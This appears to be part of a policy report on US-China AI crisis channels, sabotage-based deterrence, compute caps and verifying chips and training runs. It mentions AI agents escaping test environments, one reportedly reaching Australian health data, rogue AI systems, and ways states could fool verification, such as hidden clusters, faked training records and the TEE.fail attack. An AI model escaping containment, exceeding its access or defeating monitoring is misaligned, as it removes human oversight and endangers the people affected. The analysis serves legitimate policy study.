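The United States and China could each contact Brazil and Thailand directly. If both did, the Brazilian police might receive two requests for the same servers, with different evidence and conditions. Formal requests for legal help between countries often take months, but a gang can move to new servers in an afternoon.

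The United States and China have backed different international agreements on cybercrime. The United States belongs to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, whose members keep contact points open around the clock to preserve evidence. China is not a member, but it signed a newer UN cybercrime convention at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, which the United States did not sign there. Both countries are members of Interpol, which can pass warnings and requests between police forces but cannot make arrests.

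The incident therefore supports involving other countries more strongly than it supports a new treaty on AI. Interpol could pass on most of what the police need, but it would be less help with questions specific to AI, such as how the gang removed the safeguards, whether defenders can recognise when the model is being used, and which other models have the same flaw. The developer knows most about these questions. Kenya is not part of the channel, so it would learn the answers only if the United States, China or the developer chose to share them.

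An OpenAI agent got into Australia's health statistics during what EconoTimes reported was an internal training and evaluation exercise. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have given Australia a right to be warned.

### How much to expect from the channel

Some analysts value the channel mainly because it gives officials a reason to keep meeting. In an Associated Press report published by ABC News, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. Fudan University (2026) similarly called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising after the May summit. The trade consultations give this view some support, since they had reached their eighth round by September and produced the first AI session.

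Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could hinder them. The two governments could, for example, describe how an agent got out of a test environment without revealing how its developers trained it. Like the Incidents at Sea agreement, such an exchange would not change which side is ahead. But if an agent escapes inside a company's data centre, the rival may know only what the company's government shares.

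Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, made a more hard-headed case for dialogue at an Asia Society event in July. She said that talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI. Without it, she argued, Americans could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument could persuade sceptics in Washington, who might otherwise see talks as a concession, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible. A country that warns its rival about an escaped agent reveals which safeguards failed and perhaps what the model can do, so the trade-off between transparency and security applies to warnings as well as inspections.

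One reason to expect little from direct talks is that the American government does not want them to drift towards global governance, a position that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated after the September summit. The day before the summit, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a broader plan to the Security Council, in which countries would begin with agreements all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and then create a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have taken up alerts between themselves, but not the ban or the verification.

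The 2015 agreement supports both the optimists and the sceptics. Officials from the two countries turned a summit promise into working procedures within a few months, during a bitter dispute over hacking. But China's restraint was partly a response to threatened sanctions, and it weakened once the wider relationship did. Nobody has announced a penalty for failing to send an AI alert, and the government that should have received the alert might not find out unless the escaped system reached its own networks.

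The channel would probably help in the first hours of an incident that harms both countries without embarrassing either. The hospital attack comes close to this. An accident at a leading American or Chinese laboratory would be more like Chernobyl, because it would embarrass the country where it happened. A published list of incidents that require notice, and a joint exercise like the one planned in 2015, would be better signs of progress than another statement about human control.

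Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects that meeting to decide the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. According to Stan, the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The group therefore seems unlikely to extend the incident channel to its other members the way it extended the promise on cyber theft in 2015.

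## Proposed arrangements for AI and whether they could be verified

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing doesn't limit what either country builds, but researchers have proposed arrangements that would. These range from threats of sabotage, which need no treaty, to an international cap on the computing power used to train a model. All of them depend on each side being able to tell what the other is doing.

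### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the proposal that relies least on treaties. It proposes that governments deter rival states, keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and compete in economic and military strength. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data.

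Hendrycks and his co-authors begin their case for deterrence with an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without people. A developer could run 10,000 copies of a system that worked at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. The country that did it might gain weapons that could defeat its rival's nuclear forces, or it might lose control of the AI. Either outcome would endanger the rival, so it would have reason to sabotage the project before it finished. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that if every government expects such sabotage, none will start, and they call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

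They describe a ladder of possible attacks:

1. Spies read a developer's internal messages and break into its staff's phones.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil a training run or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre or its power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs hit a data centre or power plant.
5. The attacker strikes many data centres, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

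Governments would make this order clear in advance, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of a war. They would also build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The reasoning is the same as in the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

Terrorists are harder to deter, so the second part of the plan would limit what they can get. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, and companies would protect their models against terrorists and disloyal staff. Countries would agree never to release an open-weight model with the skills of an expert virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues would not try to fully secure American laboratories against Chinese spies, which they think would take years and drive away the many Chinese researchers who work there. That choice helps deterrence because each side can see the other's projects, but it also makes those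 projects easier to copy.

The third part, competition, includes making AI chips at home so that a blockade of Taiwan would not cut off the supply.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the same hazardous abilities that would trigger the halt, and that without verification each side would carry on in secret. Yet they hope the standoff will end with several countries jointly supervising a slow recursion and sharing its benefits, so their plan only postpones the need for an agreement.

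### Whether the threat would work

A government can only sabotage a project it knows about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a country could count its rival's chips and data centres and still miss a better algorithm, as American officials apparently did before DeepSeek released R1. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence, and attack.

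*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that an intelligence recursion is a bad place to draw the line. AI's share of research grows smoothly, so a developer can always go a little further without clearly crossing the line, and once the research is fully automated there may be little time left to respond. MIRI favours stopping the development of advanced AI much earlier.

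Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence in most projections, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold by bringing down the American power grid.

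The example is weaker than it looks. Both governments would notice a blackout at once, even if they disagreed about how bad it had to be to count, but neither can see from outside when a company's software takes over its researchers' work. Wildeford similarly points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, the nuclear attack itself.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a project for long. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restore one from before an attack. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the crisis games MIRI's analyst had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, which slowed both but never halted either. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*,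 an essay for RAND, Mazarr says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a government that refuses to stop, because that government must spend time and money on defence. Building a data centre underground, for example, could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. This is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than the original one, that a state must expect rivals to disable its project before it is finished. If sabotage only delays a project, its value depends on what governments do during the delay.

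In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney tries to quantify the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold.

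Lowering each of Delaney's guesses by ten points would change the result to 15%, and raising each by ten points would change it to 39%. He also notes that the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

The most serious objection is that the threat could start a war. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In the Cold War, each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, a government has to strike before its rival finishes building the AI, and its evidence may be wrong.

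Hendrycks and Khoja say the race creates this danger with or without their doctrine, and they are partly right. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also argues that a government that feared for its survival might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining sole control of powerful AI. But a declared policy of sabotage would give military planners on both sides a reason to prepare for attacks they might otherwise have thought unlikely.

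Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI, and that each protect its own data centres, power grids and other infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the AI industry more resilient. This contradicts MAIM, under which a fortified data centre is a provocation. The disagreement is mainly about how quickly an AI lead turns into power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which an attack would be worthwhile. If superintelligence arrived within weeks, a promise not to attack would be much harder to keep.

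Deterrence may also fail against an AI system that has already escaped. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that such a system may not fear punishment or respond to threats at all. The paper recommends monitoring for rogue AI, studying it on a computer with no outside connections, and training response teams in advance. Sabotage could at most discourage a government from running a project that might produce such a system.

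Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of attack would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A government could avoid this problem by objecting to something it can already see, such as a very large data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable forms of deterrence include verification and enforcement. Deterrence might therefore push rivals towards an agreement, but they would still have to check that it was being followed.

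### An agency, a chip bargain and a cap

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from national law and builds outwards. Training a leading model takes a huge number of scarce chips, so governments could offer access to chips as the reward for following the rules. Belfield's plan has four parts:

- Each government makes companies report any training run above 10²⁶ calculations, assess its risks beforehand, and open their data centres to auditors.
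- An International AI Agency monitors these national systems. Like the nuclear agency, it also helps its members share the technology's benefits.
- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a system certified by the agency cannot import the most advanced chips.
- The United States, its allies and private companies train the most powerful models in a joint project, which starts as a pilot. Agreements with adversaries come last.

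AI chips are well suited to such a bargain because few companies make them. According to Belfield, each kind of product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Regulators would also have only five to ten large AI developers to watch.

But conditions have become less favorable to the proposal since he wrote it. He relied partly on the American order that required companies to report large training runs, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The reward is also less attractive to China now that it is building its own chips. A certificate would tempt Beijing only if it allowed sales that Washington now bans, and American officials have not offered that.

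Belfield thinks the joint project would be more legitimate and less adversarial than a project run by one country or a few companies. Japan and Germany may see it that way, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that China would see an American crash programme as a bid for domination and might attack it. Adding American allies would probably not reassure China.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when a limit on AI should end, which most proposals leave open. He assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power used to train any one model. During the first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval, and the members would have to approve them. If the members failed to agree, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

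A member could also leave after an extraordinary event, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a data centre for leading models. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, the members would have time to respond.

None of the treaties Finke examined, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris climate agreement, ends when a defined measure of success is met. Success in AI safety would be especially hard to define. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't measure risk. A period without AI accidents is slightly more informative, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose.

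A test of the model itself can also mislead. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get an AI to give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An inspector who had relied on the first result would have raised the cap too early.

Any government could easily end Finke's cap by refusing to accept the conditions and then refusing to extend it, much as Trump let New START expire. The cap would also restrain AI less each year, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Finke accepts this and describes the cap as a limit on progress rather than a pause.

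| Proposal | Who joins | What it limits | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual sabotage | Nobody has to | Bids for AI dominance | Each side's spies, with inspections later | A supervised joint project |
| International AI Agency | Countries with rules on leading models | Unsafe or secret training | National regulators, monitored by the agency | No end date, as with the nuclear agency |
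| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip suppliers and certified buyers | Exports of advanced chips | The agency, a chip register and random audits | A country that loses its certificate loses its imports |
| Allied project | The United States, allies and companies | Training outside the project | The project's members | Agreements with adversaries come in the last phase |
| Cap on computing | NATO countries and China | Computing power per training run | Not settled, with a new body for the exit conditions | Five years, plus two if the members agree |

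### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would favour slower AI development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A request for the means to slow down is easier to support than a request for an immediate limit.

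Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing an American law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block a dangerous training run. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was seeking rules that would hold back its competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford evaluators more easily than a new company can. But the rules would also cover Anthropic, and a company without a model near the frontier would not have to wait.

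The stronger objection is that waiting could let China catch up. Finke cites an estimate that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed American developers by the full 90 days and Chinese developers did not wait, the third wait would erase that lead. The loss could be smaller, because companies could do other work while they waited. Even so, Amodei's domestic plan would eventually need a Chinese equivalent, and a way for each country to check that the other's companies were waiting.

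### Counting and locating chips

A trained model is a computer file that is easy to copy, so most verification plans begin with the hardware. Manufacturers would give every advanced chip a serial number and record each sale. Inspectors would compare these records with the chips they found in data centres. They would also watch old chips being destroyed, so that nobody could report a chip as scrapped and then sell it.

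A chip can also help show where it is. A computer at a known location sends it a coded request and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of under one millisecond means the chip is less than 100 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but not nearer. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, several such computers can locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

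Technology for locating chips is close to ready. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software for its newest chips, which customers could choose to install. The obstacle is Chinese distrust of American chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that one of its chips contained hidden tracking or shut-off features, which the company denied. A Chinese data centre whose American chips needed authorisation to keep running would be vulnerable to American pressure.

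A register would also not cover chips that predate it, including those already smuggled into China. Nor would it cover chips that Chinese companies make, unless Beijing also opened its factories to inspectors.

### What a small hidden cluster could do

Satellites can find the largest data centres because these sites take months to build and use as much power as a city. Belfield notes that the largest training run could need 5 gigawatts by 2030. But a cluster of 1,000 chips uses less than 2 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary office or factory.

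How much this matters depends on what the agreement limits. Suppose each chip is an H100, a widely used Nvidia model, and does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second during training. A thousand of them would need almost eight years to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Ten thousand would need less than ten months, but they would be harder to hide.

The margin shrinks as software improves. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the hidden cluster could use software from two years later to match the same model in one year instead of eight.

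MIRI's 2025 treaty proposal therefore sets much lower limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit. But inspectors would have to visit universities and small companies as well as a few very large companies.

Limits on training would not cover models that already exist. A group that has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on a few chips and remove its safeguards with far less computing power than training it took. Governments could only prevent this before release, by testing the model and stopping its developer from publishing it.

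### Inspecting data centres and their records

Inspectors could count chips and leave behind sealed cameras like those used at nuclear plants. The cameras are a proven technology, but they show only that the chips have stayed in place. A rack of chips looks the same whether it is running a model for customers or training a forbidden one, and a company can switch between the two without moving anything. A company could therefore start cheating in much less than the four months it takes to build a new data centre.

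To find out what the chips had been doing, inspectors would need records. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. At intervals, each chip stores a short digital fingerprint of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including the data.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and collect their fingerprints.
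4. The developer shows which part of a declared run produced each fingerprint, and the inspectors repeat a small part of the run to confirm it.

Random checks can detect banned training even when it uses a small share of a company's chips. If the share were 1%, an inspector who examined 300 of the company's chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one used for banned training. This assumes that the check never fails and that every chip is on the register.

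In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested ways to check training records. They worked mainly with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and caught a wide range of attempts to fake the record. Nobody has published a comparable test on a leading model against an opponent as capable as a government. Repeating a training run doesn't give exactly the same numbers each time, so inspectors have to accept small differences, and a cheat could try to hide false entries within that margin.

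The chips would have to report accurately even though the state being inspected owns them. Nvidia's H100 already has a secure mode that can certify what software is running without revealing the data. Banks and hospitals use such features to protect against hackers, but a state could take the server apart. In October 2025 American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. Using less than $1,000 of equipment connected to a server's memory, they extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to authenticate themselves, and showed that an attacker could use those keys to undermine Nvidia's certification as well. A treaty would need hardware that is harder to tamper with, or cameras and seals to show that nobody had opened the server.

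### Proofs that reveal no secrets

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the inputs. In principle, a company could prove that it had run an approved model, or trained one within the rules, while keeping the model secret. This would greatly ease the trade-off between transparency and security.

Zero-knowledge proofs work, but so far only at small scale. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, proved that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given output. The proof took just under 15 minutes to make and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Training is much harder to prove. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters.

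A model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times larger. If the time grew in proportion, one step would take almost three years on the same equipment, and a full training run has many thousands of steps. More machines and better methods would reduce the time, but the gap is too large for a treaty to rely on the technique soon. Even a perfect proof would cover only the calculation the company had declared, and could not rule out a second data centre.

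Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could do the inspecting instead. It would read a developer's code and commands on site and report only whether the developer had complied. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. Both governments would first need a reliable way to check that nobody had tampered with the AI inspector and that the developer could not fool it.

### Who could run the checks

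| Check | What two powers could do alone | Whom else they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Finding large data centres | Use satellites and spies | Nobody, though host countries could confirm the findings |
| Counting chips | Count those in their own data centres | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, for production records |
| Locating chips | Time the signals, if both trust the hardware | Countries that host the timing computers |
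| Inspecting data centres | Visit each other's sites, as under New START | Neutral inspectors for secret sites, and host countries for sites abroad |
| Checking training records | Repeat parts of a run | A neutral laboratory, if neither will show the other its models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Check the mathematics themselves | Nobody for the proof, but suppliers to show that no chips are missing |

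Two governments could begin by checking the largest data centres, which they can already see. More detailed checks would create more need for a third party. If American or Chinese inspectors repeated part of a training run in the other country, they would learn how the model worked. A neutral laboratory could do the check instead and tell both governments only whether the run complied with the agreement.

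Supplier countries matter because their records could help verify chip sales. Beijing would have little reason to believe American figures for how many chips Nvidia had sold. Records from the Taiwanese factories that make the chips, and from the South Korean companies that supply much of their memory, would be harder for Washington to falsify. Beijing doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state, so an agreement would need a way to use Taiwanese records without making Taiwan a party. China's own chip factories would need similar checks, because other countries would doubt Beijing's figures.
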